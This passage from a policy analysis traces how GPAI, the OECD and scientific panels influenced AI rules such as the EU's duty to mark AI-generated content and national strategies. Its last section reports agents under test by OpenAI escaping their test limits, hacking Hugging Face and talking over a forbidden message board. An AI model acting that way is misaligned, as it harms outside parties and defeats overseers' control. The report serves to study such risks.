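The GPAI work most likely to have had real influence came from the old structure. Academics leading a social media governance project in its Responsible AI working group worried that people would soon be unable to tell AI-generated text and pictures from human work, and in 2023 they proposed a law to address this. GPAI published the first version of the proposal, and a revised version, *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi et al., 2023), followed in October. Alistair Knott and Dino Pedreschi are computer scientists in Wellington and Pisa respectively, and their ten co-authors included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

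They predict that detectors that examine only the finished text or picture will become less reliable as generators improve, because the patterns that distinguish the output from human work will fade. Reliable detection therefore requires help from the company that runs the generator. The company can add a watermark, a hidden pattern that a matching detector recognises. It can also keep a private log of everything the system produces and search it much as a university searches for plagiarism. Only the company can do either, so they argue that the law should make it responsible.

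Knott and colleagues proposed that any organisation developing a foundation model for public use should have to demonstrate a reliable detector of AI-generated content before release, then make the detector free to the public. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other companies can build products.) A user would upload a passage and receive a probability that AI had written it. Regulators would judge the detector's reliability by testing it on human and AI material that was not in its training data. The law would not name a detection technique, because any technique might become obsolete.

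They acknowledged that paraphrasing software can remove some watermarks and that anyone can copy and alter an open-source model. They expected an arms race between detection and evasion, and asked only that detectors work against current evasion methods.

In a second paper, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, reported success. They wrote that the proposal, together with allied efforts, had been "influential in shaping some new legal and organisational directives". They meant the EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. The order of events gives a first check on this:

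- December 2022: EU ministers settle their draft of the AI Act. People who publish deepfakes must label them, but companies that build generators have no duty to make the output detectable.
- 14 June 2023: The European Parliament adopts its draft, which calls for transparency about AI-generated content.
- 21 July 2023: Seven American AI companies make voluntary promises to the White House, including watermarks or similar measures for AI-generated audio and visual content.
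- 25 July 2023: Bengio and Russell testify at a US Senate hearing on AI, alongside Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Much of the discussion concerns how to identify AI-generated content.
- 28 October 2023: The journal version of the proposal appears.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs the executive order.
- 9 December 2023: EU negotiators reach a provisional deal on the AI Act. The final text includes Article 50(2), which requires companies to make AI-generated content detectable.
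- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.

The ministers' draft came too early for the proposal to have affected it. It is harder to tell whether the proposal affected Parliament's draft. In October 2023 Knott and colleagues wrote that Parliament had made "some reference" to their proposal, citing a recital on generative models. The recital calls for transparency that the models' content is generated by AI, not a human. Knott and colleagues wanted it to be more precise. It doesn't mention a detector, and an MEP might have written it without having heard of GPAI.

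Neither draft contained the central idea, but the final Act does, so negotiators must have added it in the second half of 2023. The proposal was in circulation then, and its best-known supporters were speaking to legislators. This timing is consistent with the proposal having influenced the Act. However, ChatGPT had been out for about a year, and almost everyone concerned with AI was discussing watermarks, so the idea could also have come from elsewhere.

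### What the experts asked for and what the EU enacted

Article 50(2) requires companies whose AI systems generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The June 2026 *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how they can comply. Independent experts wrote it in a drafting process organised by the European Commission. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that signs can rely on its measures to meet the duty, and a company that doesn't must show that its own methods are good enough.

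| | Proposal, 2023 | Article 50(2) | Code of practice, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Developers of foundation models for public use | Providers of generative AI systems | Providers that sign |
| What they must supply | A reliable detector | Marked and detectable output | Usually signed metadata and a hidden watermark, plus a detector |
| Proof before release | Required | No such condition | Testing and records that regulators can review |
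| Public access to a detector | Free to everyone | Not mentioned | Free in most cases, but companies may restrict text detectors to verified experts |
| Main allowance | The detector need only withstand current methods of evasion | Duty applies "as far as this is technically feasible", considering cost | No watermark for very short text |

The EU left out the toughest part of the proposal. Knott and colleagues wanted to keep a generator off the market until its developer had shown that the detector worked. Under the Act, a company can launch first, and a regulator has to find out afterwards that the marks are inadequate. The article also does not provide for a free public tool to read the marks, and without one, teachers and journalists gain little from marks that only a machine can read.

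The proposal and Article 50(2) also differ on who must act. The proposal covered only the few companies that build foundation models, not the many that build on top of them. A small firm that turns someone else's model into a picture app would have had no duty under the proposal. It has one under Article 50(2), although the code lets it use marks that the model's developer has added.

The biggest similarity is that both cover text and make the company that builds the generator responsible for detection. Knott and colleagues welcomed this, along with the Act's general wording, which leaves room for new techniques. But the Act is less neutral about technique than they suggested, because it requires content to be marked as well as detectable. A company that only kept a private log would probably not meet the marking requirement.

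### How much credit the proposal deserves

The most telling match is in Recital 133, which explains the article. It lists techniques that companies might use, including watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods and "logging methods". Few people were talking about logs in 2023, but Knott and colleagues had singled them out as an option that needed more attention. They later noted with approval that the recital included them.

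The match isn't conclusive. Knott and colleagues took the idea from another 2023 research paper, which an adviser in Brussels could just as easily have read. "Logging" is also a familiar word in the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to record events.

Most of the rest of the idea could have come from several sources. China had required companies offering synthetic media tools to add technical marks since January 2023. The Commission's 2021 draft had a rule on labelling deepfakes, which negotiators could extend from the people who publish them to the companies whose tools make them. Media and technology companies had been working on C2PA, a technical standard that attaches a record of origin to a picture or video. The recital's reference to proving "provenance and authenticity" sounds much more like C2PA than a detector.

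The companies' promises to the White House are another likely source, but they covered only sound and pictures. The AI Act also covers text, which is harder to watermark and was central to the GPAI proposal. This counts somewhat in the proposal's favour. (China's rules covered text as well.)

The AI Act would probably have contained some duty to mark AI-generated content even without the GPAI project. The project may have helped to extend the duty to text, or to add the word "detectable" alongside "marked". Drafts from autumn 2023 and interviews with the negotiators could settle this, but Knott and colleagues provide neither. Their statement that policymakers responded well to the proposal is some evidence, since they talked to policymakers, but advocates often perceive more agreement than there is.

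Their claim about the American order is weaker. Bengio and Russell spoke to senators, who do not write executive orders, and the White House had obtained the companies' promises four days before the hearing. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to report on existing methods of labelling and detecting synthetic content and to develop guidance for government agencies. It did not require AI companies to build detectors. These are organisational changes, and Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after it was issued.

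Even if the experts did influence the AI Act, it is unclear how much credit GPAI deserves. Bengio and Russell are among the best-known AI researchers, and the Senate would probably have invited them even if GPAI had never existed. But the project did bring them together with less famous specialists who had worked out a specific rule. Both versions of the 2023 proposal gave their authors' personal opinions, not necessarily those of GPAI or its members.

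That disclaimer recalls the dispute over GPAI's mandate, in which several governments had insisted that its experts make tools and leave policy alone. The project with the best claim to influence ignored this division and told legislators what to enact. CEIMIA, which supported the working group, left the proposal out of the main projects in its director's message for 2023–24, although the EU had agreed on Article 50(2) by then. The centre counted impressions on X but apparently did not think to look for the proposal's influence in that article.

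### The duty since August 2026

The code of practice links the GPAI project to EU rules more clearly than the Act does. Pedreschi, the second author of both papers, was one of two vice-chairs of the group that drafted the code's section for providers, which was chaired by Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics in Sheffield. The code restores part of what the Act left out. Companies that sign must provide detectors to users, researchers and others, mostly for free, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. Smaller companies may charge if the detector is expensive to run.

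In this case, at least, the route of influence is documented. But the Act already required content to be detectable, so any competent drafting group would have had to address detectors. AI companies, civil society organisations and other academics also took part, and the Commission and a board of national officials assessed the result. The European Commission, not GPAI, chose Pedreschi when it selected the chairs and vice-chairs from applicants in October 2025. The episode is probably best understood as an expert carrying an idea from one body to another, which is roughly what Haas expected members of an epistemic community to do.

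The code falls short of the 2023 proposal on text. Free-form text cannot store metadata, so the code requires only a watermark, and it exempts very short passages from that. Because watermarks are less reliable in short texts, companies may restrict their text detectors to verified experts. A teacher who suspects that a student used AI to write an essay might therefore have no right to use them. Detectors that look for signs of AI in unmarked content are optional because the drafters did not consider them mature enough.

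Article 50(2) of the AI Act has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026) gave companies that had put a generator on the market before August until 2 December to comply (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). A company that fails to mark its output now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

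By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the code's section for providers. The European Commission (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. Anthropic announced in August that its future Claude models would watermark their text (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The method slightly influences the model's choice of words and adds no hidden characters. Critics replied that this must make the writing worse. Bontcheva answered, and Pedreschi agreed, that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the code sets a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

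Companies would probably not all have done this voluntarily. Knott and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had kept an accurate detector for ChatGPT's text unreleased for two years. In a survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30 per cent said they would use it less if it supported reliable detection and a rival product did not. A legal duty on every company removes most of the disadvantage of offering detection when rivals don't. Article 50(2) therefore counts as a change at the level of decisions, whoever first thought of it. Its practical effect will depend on enforcement, and the duty has covered older generators for only a few days.

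## Case histories of governments that took or refused advice

The EU's duty to mark AI-generated content is one of the better examples of an expert network's influence. Studying only good results would overstate that influence, because national governments can also ignore advice or take only the parts they already liked. Costa Rica, Canada, Japan and the United States all endorsed the OECD AI Principles in 2019 but have used the networks in very different ways.

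### Costa Rica's many helpers

Costa Rica endorsed the Principles while it was still applying to join the OECD, which it joined in 2021. An applicant has good reason to accept the OECD's standards whatever it thinks of them, so this is weak evidence that the government was persuaded. The endorsement also didn't lead straight to an AI strategy. Paula Bogantes, as science minister, told Latin Times that the country had no national roadmap for AI when her government took office in 2022.

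When Costa Rica's science ministry, MICITT, did start on a strategy, its main partner was UNESCO. The Tico Times' *In Central America, Costa Rica will be the first country to implement* (March 2023) reported that the ministry had signed a letter of commitment and would follow UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, with support from the development bank CAF, and present the strategy that August. fAIr LAC, the AI programme of the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), also worked with MICITT on an event to plan the strategy, according to Q Costa Rica.

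MICITT's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Costa Rica* (2024) came out in October 2024, fourteen months late. It copies in full both sentences of the OECD's revised definition of an AI system. It also adopts the OECD's model of an AI system's life cycle, which runs from design and data through testing and deployment to monitoring. The OECD adopted the revised definition in November 2023, after the strategy was due, so ministry staff must have written or rewritten this part well after UNESCO began helping, and they chose the OECD's text for it.

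The copying seems to have been fairly shallow. Just below the definition, MICITT says the OECD describes AI as performing tasks that typically require human intelligence, a comparison that the OECD's definition avoids. It also dates the latest update of the Principles to 2023, although the OECD had revised them again in May 2024, five months before the strategy appeared.

MICITT thanked 25 organisations and government offices, including the OECD, without explaining what any of them did. The OECD's wording could easily have entered the strategy through Costa Rica's participation in the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance and in GPAI. A draft from the summer of 2023 would be much more useful than the acknowledgements, because it would show whether the strategy's goals were already in place when UNESCO was the main adviser.

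MICITT's *Plan de Acción Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial Costa Rica 2024* (2025) gives measures an indicator, a target for 2024–27, a responsible body and a partner. These are real administrative commitments, but any competent ministry would write an action plan in roughly this form. The first line of action is only to propose an ethical and legal framework.

Binding rules have come more slowly. In May 2026, the OECD's database still listed the *Law for the Responsible Promotion of Artificial Intelligence in Costa Rica*, a general AI bill from October 2023, as a proposal. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* lists another bill, from 2024, as proposed or under development. The 2023 bill is older than both the strategy and the revised definition, so neither prompted it.

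### What the OECD offers other governments

Costa Rica's influence on the OECD is easier to document than the reverse. In June 2025, Costa Rica chaired the annual meeting of OECD ministers that initiated the AI Policy Toolkit, GPAI's website for mapping national AI policies and finding examples from elsewhere. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, the website's AI search tool displays each answer beside the original document so that users can check it.

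OECD staff designed the toolkit, drawing on written comments from OECD and GPAI delegates and on regional workshops held between August 2025 and March 2026. Costa Rica hosted the Latin American workshop with the OECD and the IDB. Several governments that already had well-developed AI policies, including Italy, France, Korea, Japan and Britain, supported the project.

A Costa Rican minister introduced the toolkit's first version in June 2026. In *The OECD AI Policy Toolkit*, a post on the OECD's website, the minister wrote that agreeing on principles is rarely the hardest part and that governments struggle more to find comparable examples of how others applied them. Adherents made similar complaints in the OECD's 2024 review. The minister also expected to be able to point to concrete cases of the toolkit's effect within a year, by June 2027.

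Southeast Asian governments have had similar help. With support from Japan and Britain, the OECD held a policy roundtable in Tokyo in 2025 and toolkit workshops in Bangkok in 2025 and 2026. According to the OECD's account, participants wanted to know which measures to take first and how to get ministries to work together. Its example of a practical response is Singapore, which relies on existing laws, voluntary guidance and a testing tool called AI Verify. Singapore had all of these before the first workshop.

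The OECD also reviews individual countries' AI policies, and Egypt may be the best place to test whether these reviews change policy. Egypt launched its first AI strategy in 2021 and endorsed the Principles that year. The OECD published a review of Egypt's AI policy in 2024, and the government issued a second strategy in January 2025. A researcher could list the review's recommendations, remove those already in the 2021 strategy, and count how many of the rest appear in the 2025 one. A high count wouldn't prove that the review changed the strategy, because reviewers talk to the officials who write it and may recommend what those officials already plan to do.

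### Canada's AI bill

GPAI's influence should be easiest to find in Canada, which proposed the body and hosts one of its centres. But according to the ISED evaluation, Canada launched its national AI strategy in 2017, before GPAI existed, with C$125 million, mainly for research talent. It renewed the strategy in 2021, after GPAI began work, with C$443.8 million over ten years. Most of the renewal money went to research and commercialisation, consistent with the aims of keeping AI researchers in Canada and selling more of their inventions. Standards, the part closest to GPAI's work on responsible AI, received C$8.6 million, or about 2 per cent.

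The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, was a better opportunity for influence. It would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems but left ministers to decide later which systems those were. Its definition of an AI system named particular techniques, such as neural networks and genetic algorithms, much as the European Commission's first draft had.

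In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent Parliament a long list of amendments. The letter and its annex (ISED, 2023) explain each change. A new definition of an AI system would drop the list of techniques and rely on inference, to bring the bill closer to the definition the OECD had adopted twenty days earlier. Other changes followed the EU's AI Act. Companies' duties would begin only when a system reached the market, and anyone who substantially modified a system would become responsible for it.

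Champagne told the committee in early October, before the OECD Council formally adopted its text, that international alignment was one of the planned changes. Canada knew what was coming because it had taken part in the OECD's work, where the annex describes it as "a leading player in discussions on a new definition". So Canadian officials helped write the international text and then used it as a reason to change the bill at home, which makes the finished documents poor evidence of who influenced whom.

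The new wording also only approximately matched the OECD's. A commentary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright presents it as the OECD's definition, but the new wording begins with "a technological system that, using a model, makes inferences", where the OECD has "a machine-based system". Businesses had asked for alignment because definitions that varied between countries would cost them money. The amendment, which required no sacrifice from the government, is good evidence that the OECD's work affected the wording of a bill.

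The annex mentions GPAI only once, in a list of international forums where Canada had been active. It also sets out seven classes of high-impact system: hiring, access to services, biometrics, online content, health care, courts and policing. GPAI's influence is most likely to appear in the online content class, because its social media project had been studying recommendation algorithms since 2021. But ISED explained that class in terms of discrimination, free expression and harm to children, and did not refer to GPAI's research. Many other people were worried about social media in 2023, so ISED could have included the class without GPAI's influence.

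### GPAI's experts in Parliament

Several people from GPAI told Canadian MPs what they thought was missing from the bill. Alexandre Shee is the most useful case for testing their influence. Shee, a lawyer and AI executive who was about to become co-chair of GPAI's working group on the future of work, appeared before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology soon after Champagne's amendments came out.

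Shee argued that the bill ignored the people who collect and label the data that AI systems learn from, which he said was 80 per cent of the work in AI. Many of these people are badly paid and live in poorer countries, and some are children. He wanted companies to disclose how they obtain and label their data and to show they had taken steps to avoid child and forced labour. Canada had recently passed a similar disclosure law for other supply chains. Shee listed GPAI among the organisations that had documented the abuses.

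This proposal would have been a good test of GPAI's influence because it was specific, came from a GPAI expert, was absent from both the bill and the amendments, and would have been disliked by some companies. If it had appeared in the final law, GPAI would have had a strong claim to some of the credit.

Catherine Régis, a Montréal law professor who had just finished two years as co-chair of GPAI's responsible AI group, testified in February 2024. She appeared as an individual, according to the committee's *Evidence of meeting #108 for Industry, Science and Technology*. Régis wanted the proposed AI commissioner to be independent of the industry ministry, which funds AI and would also have regulated it. She also wanted companies to assess their systems' effects on human rights. The international bodies she listed as working on such assessments were the Council of Europe, the EU and UNESCO.

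Yoshua Bengio, who had worked on GPAI's detector proposal, spoke at the same hearing and asked for a register of the most capable systems and for proof of safety before their release. He too left GPAI out when he listed international forums where he had recently given advice. Witnesses don't have to mention every committee they have sat on, but GPAI's experts apparently didn't think its name would help persuade Canadian MPs.

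Other witnesses attacked how the government had written the bill. Bianca Wylie, a specialist in public-interest technology, blamed "a highly insular, extremely small circle of people". One MP said the minister's list of about 300 consultations, all held after the government introduced the bill, included 216 with businesses and 28 with academics. Nobody has documented that officials with GPAI experience were among the small circle that wrote the first version. Interviews with those officials are the main evidence missing from the Canadian case.

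The bill died in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament suspended. KYE Protocol's *AIDA — Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Bill C-27, federal)* confirms that it is not in force. MPs never held a final vote on Shee's or Régis's ideas, so the bill's failure was not a refusal of GPAI's advice. The government was left with a voluntary code for generative AI from September 2023, which Hogan Lovells describes as a temporary measure until formal regulation took effect.

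### Canada's 2026 strategy

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), from Mark Carney's government, promises new privacy and online safety laws but no general AI act. It credits a 28-member task force and more than 11,000 public submissions. It mentions the OECD once, as the source of a survey of workers, and GPAI once, as an example of how Canada "has led the world on AI governance before".

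The spending is mostly about adoption and independence from foreign technology:

- C$700 million to give smaller companies affordable computing power in Canada;
- C$500 million to help AI companies grow without moving abroad;
- another C$500 million to spread the use of AI through regional agencies;
- C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

The OECD Principles also recommend investment in computing and skills, so none of this contradicts them. But the government cites domestic problems as its reason for the spending. Only 12 per cent of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and foreign companies own most of the country's AI computing capacity.

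For new international work, Canada turned to the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which it had launched with Germany in February 2026. Its members are supposed to share AI models and infrastructure and agree on standards for evaluating AI systems. Developing such standards is the sort of applied work that GPAI's centres do, so a government that valued GPAI highly could have given them the job.

CEIMIA, GPAI's centre in Montréal, welcomed the strategy on the day it came out, said it aligned with the centre's mission and offered to help carry it out (CEIMIA, 2026). CEIMIA did not claim to have shaped the text. Because it depends on government money, it had good reason to mention any influence it had, so the omission is mild evidence that it had little.

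Some members of the task force may have picked up ideas through GPAI, and checking their individual recommendations could show whether they did. Parliament's industry committee was again taking evidence on AI regulation three days before the strategy appeared (*Evidence Number 041*, 2026).

### Japan gives the OECD a job

Japan has been unusually good at getting international bodies to work on its ideas. It proposed common AI principles to the G7 in 2016, and the OECD took up the subject the same year. Japan published its own principles for "human-centric" AI in March 2019, two months before the OECD adopted its text. In 2021, an expert group at the economy ministry concluded that general binding rules for AI were unnecessary for the time being.

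Japan next held the G7 presidency in 2023, when ChatGPT had made AI an urgent subject for every member. At the Hiroshima summit that May, the G7 leaders began talks on advanced AI, which became known as the Hiroshima process. By the end of October they had agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI systems. Its 11 actions include testing systems for risks before and after release, reporting on their limits and developing ways to identify AI-generated content.

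The G7 has no permanent staff to follow up on such a code, so it asked the OECD to design a reporting framework, which opened in February 2025. Companies answer questions on seven themes, such as risk evaluation, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers. Companies submitted 25 reports in 2025. In May 2026, the OECD released a simpler version with more tick-box questions, which make companies easier to compare. It received another 31 reports between June and September.

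That is a respectable response to a voluntary scheme. But the OECD had opened the second version to a wider range of organisations, including smaller ones, so the larger number may not mean that more developers of advanced AI are taking part. The reports also describe what companies do without showing whether they would have done it anyway.

A single Japanese official, Yoichi Iida, was sometimes the link between Japan and the OECD. He led the Hiroshima talks and has also chaired the OECD's digital policy committee, which approves the OECD's AI reports. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI an Oecd Toolkit* describes a session on the OECD's toolkit that Iida moderated and Costa Rica led. Japan has also helped pay for the OECD's work in Southeast Asia, where OECD staff promote the Hiroshima framework to other governments.

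The Hiroshima process did affect policy in Japan. In April 2024 the government published guidelines for business asking developers of advanced AI to follow the Hiroshima principles. The AI promotion law of May 2025 requires the government to issue guidelines consistent with international norms, and imposes no fines. Japanese companies now have voluntary guidelines that follow international norms Japan had done more than most countries to create.

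Without the OECD, Japan would very probably still have chosen voluntary rules, since it preferred them before the Hiroshima process began. Through the OECD, it gained a group of foreign governments that accepted the same approach, which helps Japanese companies that sell abroad. Japan's influence on the OECD is much better documented than any OECD influence on Japan. The most interesting evidence would be minutes of the G7 talks, which would show whether other members made Japan accept something it didn't want.

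### The United States before and after 2025

The United States also had a policy before the OECD did. In February 2019, three months before the OECD Principles came out, President Trump signed an executive order that called for AI research, access to government data and computing, suitable technical standards and regulation, training for workers, and international engagement. The OECD's five recommendations to governments cover almost the same topics in almost the same order. American officials were taking part in the OECD's work at the time, so ideas could have passed in either direction.

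Michael Kratsios, then a senior White House technology official, spoke in support of the OECD AI Principles in Paris in May 2019. American policy over the next few years was broadly in line with them under both Donald Trump and Joe Biden. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the priorities of a government that had endorsed the Principles suddenly changed, which created something close to a natural experiment.

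| Policy | Origin | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI based on the OECD's | Act of Congress, 2020 | Stayed in law, and Trump used it in new orders |
| Public lists of how federal agencies use AI | Trump's order of December 2020, then an Act of Congress in 2022 | Continued |
| Guidance on AI risks from the standards agency NIST | Required by the 2020 Act, published in 2023 | Stayed in use, but the White House asked for changes |
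| Duty of companies to report safety tests of the most powerful models | Biden's order of October 2023 | Ended when Trump revoked the order |
| Safeguards for federal agencies' riskier uses of AI | White House memorandum under Biden, 2024 | Replaced by a shorter set, which kept each agency's chief AI officer |
| AI Safety Institute | Biden's government, 2023 | Renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on security and competitiveness |

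Whether a policy survived depended mostly on its legal form and on who had started it. Congress would have had to repeal the definition, and nobody had much reason to try. The lists of AI uses, which Trump had started himself, also survived. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, which a president can do with a signature. Similarity to the OECD's advice doesn't seem to have protected any of these policies.

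The dispute over NIST's guidance is the most direct conflict with the OECD. In July 2025 the White House recommended, in its plan for winning what it called the AI race, that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance. The OECD's Principles call for fairness, and the May 2024 revision, which the United States had supported, added passages on disinformation and environmental sustainability. The OECD could do nothing about the recommendation because the Principles are not binding.

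Kratsios had also returned, as director of the White House science office. In September 2025 he told the United Nations that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. This was not strictly a reversal, since the Principles leave every decision to governments. That freedom may help explain why the first Trump administration could accept them so easily.

For the United States, the most useful missing documents are the early drafts of the 2020 Act and the correspondence of the congressional staff who wrote it. They could show who brought the OECD experts' wording to Congress. It would also help to know whether anyone in the White House raised the Principles when officials discussed what to remove from NIST's guidance. If nobody did, the Principles had little influence even on a government that had helped to write them.

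### Where advice met an economic or security aim

The five tests give a similar result in all four countries. The evidence is strongest on wording and weakest on cost.

| Test | Costa Rica | Canada | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Passed for the definition | Passed for the 2023 amendment, failed for the 2017 strategy | Failed: the preference for voluntary rules came first | Passed for the 2020 Act, failed for the 2019 order |
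| Wording | Exact copy | Loose match | Hiroshima principles in business guidelines, but no OECD definition in the law | Close copy in the 2020 Act |
| Channel | Officials in OECD and GPAI meetings | Officials at the OECD, GPAI experts in Parliament | Iida and other officials | Officials at the OECD, but unknown for Congress |
| Cost to the government | Low | Low for the definition, and MPs never voted on the costlier ideas | Low | Low for the policies that survived |
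| Counterfactual | Unclear: UNESCO was already helping | A different definition | Probably the same voluntary rules | Unclear for the Act |
| Highest level with good evidence | Wording | Wording, in a bill that failed | Wording | Wording, with some effect on NIST's methods |

None of the four governments clearly gave up an economic or security aim because an expert network advised it to. The United States moved away from the Principles when it asked NIST to drop subjects they cover. Canada's case is less clear, because its bill died for other reasons. But when the new government could start again, it put most of its money into adoption and domestic computing, and left out both a general AI law and the independent commissioner Régis had wanted.

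Open conflicts were rare, probably because national delegates have to approve the OECD's recommendations and can remove anything their governments would strongly oppose before it is published. The advice that remains is usually easy to accept. The more demanding proposals came from people such as Shee, Régis and Bengio, who could ask for what they wanted because they spoke only for themselves. To find out how often governments refuse expert advice, researchers would need the proposals that delegates cut from OECD drafts, which the OECD does not normally publish.

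The EU's marking duty shows that costly advice can sometimes become law. But most of the largest companies it affects are American, so European governments had less to lose than the United States would have had. A European rule that hurt Europe's own AI companies would be a harder test of whether governments will take such advice.

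## How governments have received the scientific panels on AI

Experts at the OECD and GPAI drafted principles, definitions and proposals that governments could accept or refuse. The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel produce scientific assessments, and their mandates keep them from recommending policies. They can therefore influence policy only if a minister learns something from them that officials at home hadn't said, or hadn't said convincingly, and acts on it.

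### The International AI Safety Report

For the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one adviser (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to the report, but the advisers gave "technical feedback only", according to its list of contributors.

The advisers' other job, which matters more for influence, is to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's notice about the advisory panel, *International AI Safety Report*. Some members are much better placed to do this than others. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, whose job is to brief ministers, while Brazil nominated a professor at the University of São Paulo. Published documents would probably not record any influence Nemer had through conversations with ministers.

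Britain has the closest connection to the report, which it commissioned. It also agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term international home for it (UK government, 2025). The secretariat sits in Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed in February 2026.

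A briefing from the House of Lords Library, which prepares research for members of Britain's upper house, draws on the report to explain how people might lose control of AI. It adopts the report's distinction between passive loss of control, in which people no longer supervise AI systems properly, and active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control.

The Library clearly treated the report as an authority, and peers who read the briefing may now use its categories. But this shows only that the report drew attention or, at most, influenced wording. The same is true of the Australian Government's web page *International AI safety report 2026*, which summarises the findings and names Australia's adviser, Liming Zhu of the national science agency. A consultation that proposed a rule because of one of the report's findings would be much stronger evidence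 of influence on policy.

Even then, it would be hard to know what a government would have done without the report. The report summarises published research, so a well-staffed ministry could have found the same studies on its own. It should matter most to governments with few AI specialists, and in arguments where officials need a source that several countries helped to set up.

### A panel that the United States opposed

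The Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, itself a group of experts, recommended creating the UN Panel, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 with little dispute. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that Denmark's delegate, speaking for the EU, praised the consensus on the resolution.

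That consensus lasted less than six months. When the Assembly met in February 2026 to appoint the members, the United States demanded a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with the United States, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained and the other 72 members recorded no vote. WTOP (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as Russia and China.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises what each delegation wanted:

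- The United States called the Panel and the associated Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It told the UN to stick to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid.
- China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure, as a "core issue". The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote.
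- Britain said that governments would use the Panel's reports only if they trusted its independence and rigour. It urged the members to publish their rules for handling evidence and disagreements.
- Ukraine objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated, citing close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

Governments risked very little by voting for the Panel, because it can't inspect a company or bind a state, and its mandate excludes military AI. China's support is therefore weak evidence that Beijing would accept an unwelcome finding. The United States seems to object to what the findings might lead to, since the Panel itself has no power to regulate anything.

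The forty members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, and will serve until February 2029. The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Yoshua Bengio. Because Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, agreement between the panel and the report is not fully independent confirmation.

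### What the Panel told governments in July

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July. Its central finding is that AI capabilities are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The Panel described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who need evidence before they regulate but may get it too late to act.

Much of the report concerns who holds information and power. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

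The Panel also gave a lot of space to poorer countries' lack of infrastructure, skills and influence, as China and the Group of 77 had asked. The Panel may have been responding to them, but a group with members from Burkina Faso, Pakistan and Uganda might well have chosen the subject anyway.

The members stayed fairly close to their non-prescriptive mandate, though they said that AI in neglected languages needs "proactive investment" and that a global AI fund proposed by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, might help. At the launch, Guterres went much further and told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The American worry about the Panel therefore has some basis, because politicians can use a scientific body's work to support advice that the body itself avoids giving.

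News agencies widely reported the warning. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) emphasized Bengio's statement that science could not rule out catastrophic harm. Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted the same statement in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) but reported no response from the Chinese government.

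The report was supposed to inform the first Global Dialogue, which opened in Geneva five days later. Diplomats had received an informal briefing on the Panel at the General Assembly on 19 June, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript, but governments had only five days to read the report's nearly 60 pages, consult their ministries and change their positions. Most had probably settled what they would say in Geneva before the report came out.

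### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

The Panel had a better chance to influence events after an incident in July. AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around the limits of the test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had communicated through a message board that they weren't supposed to use.

On 21 September the Panel published a brief about the breach, its first on a single subject. The press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) gives the main findings. Researchers had long thought that loss of control would require three things: an AI system with a goal its developers didn't intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. Bengio said that all three had now occurred together in a real system.
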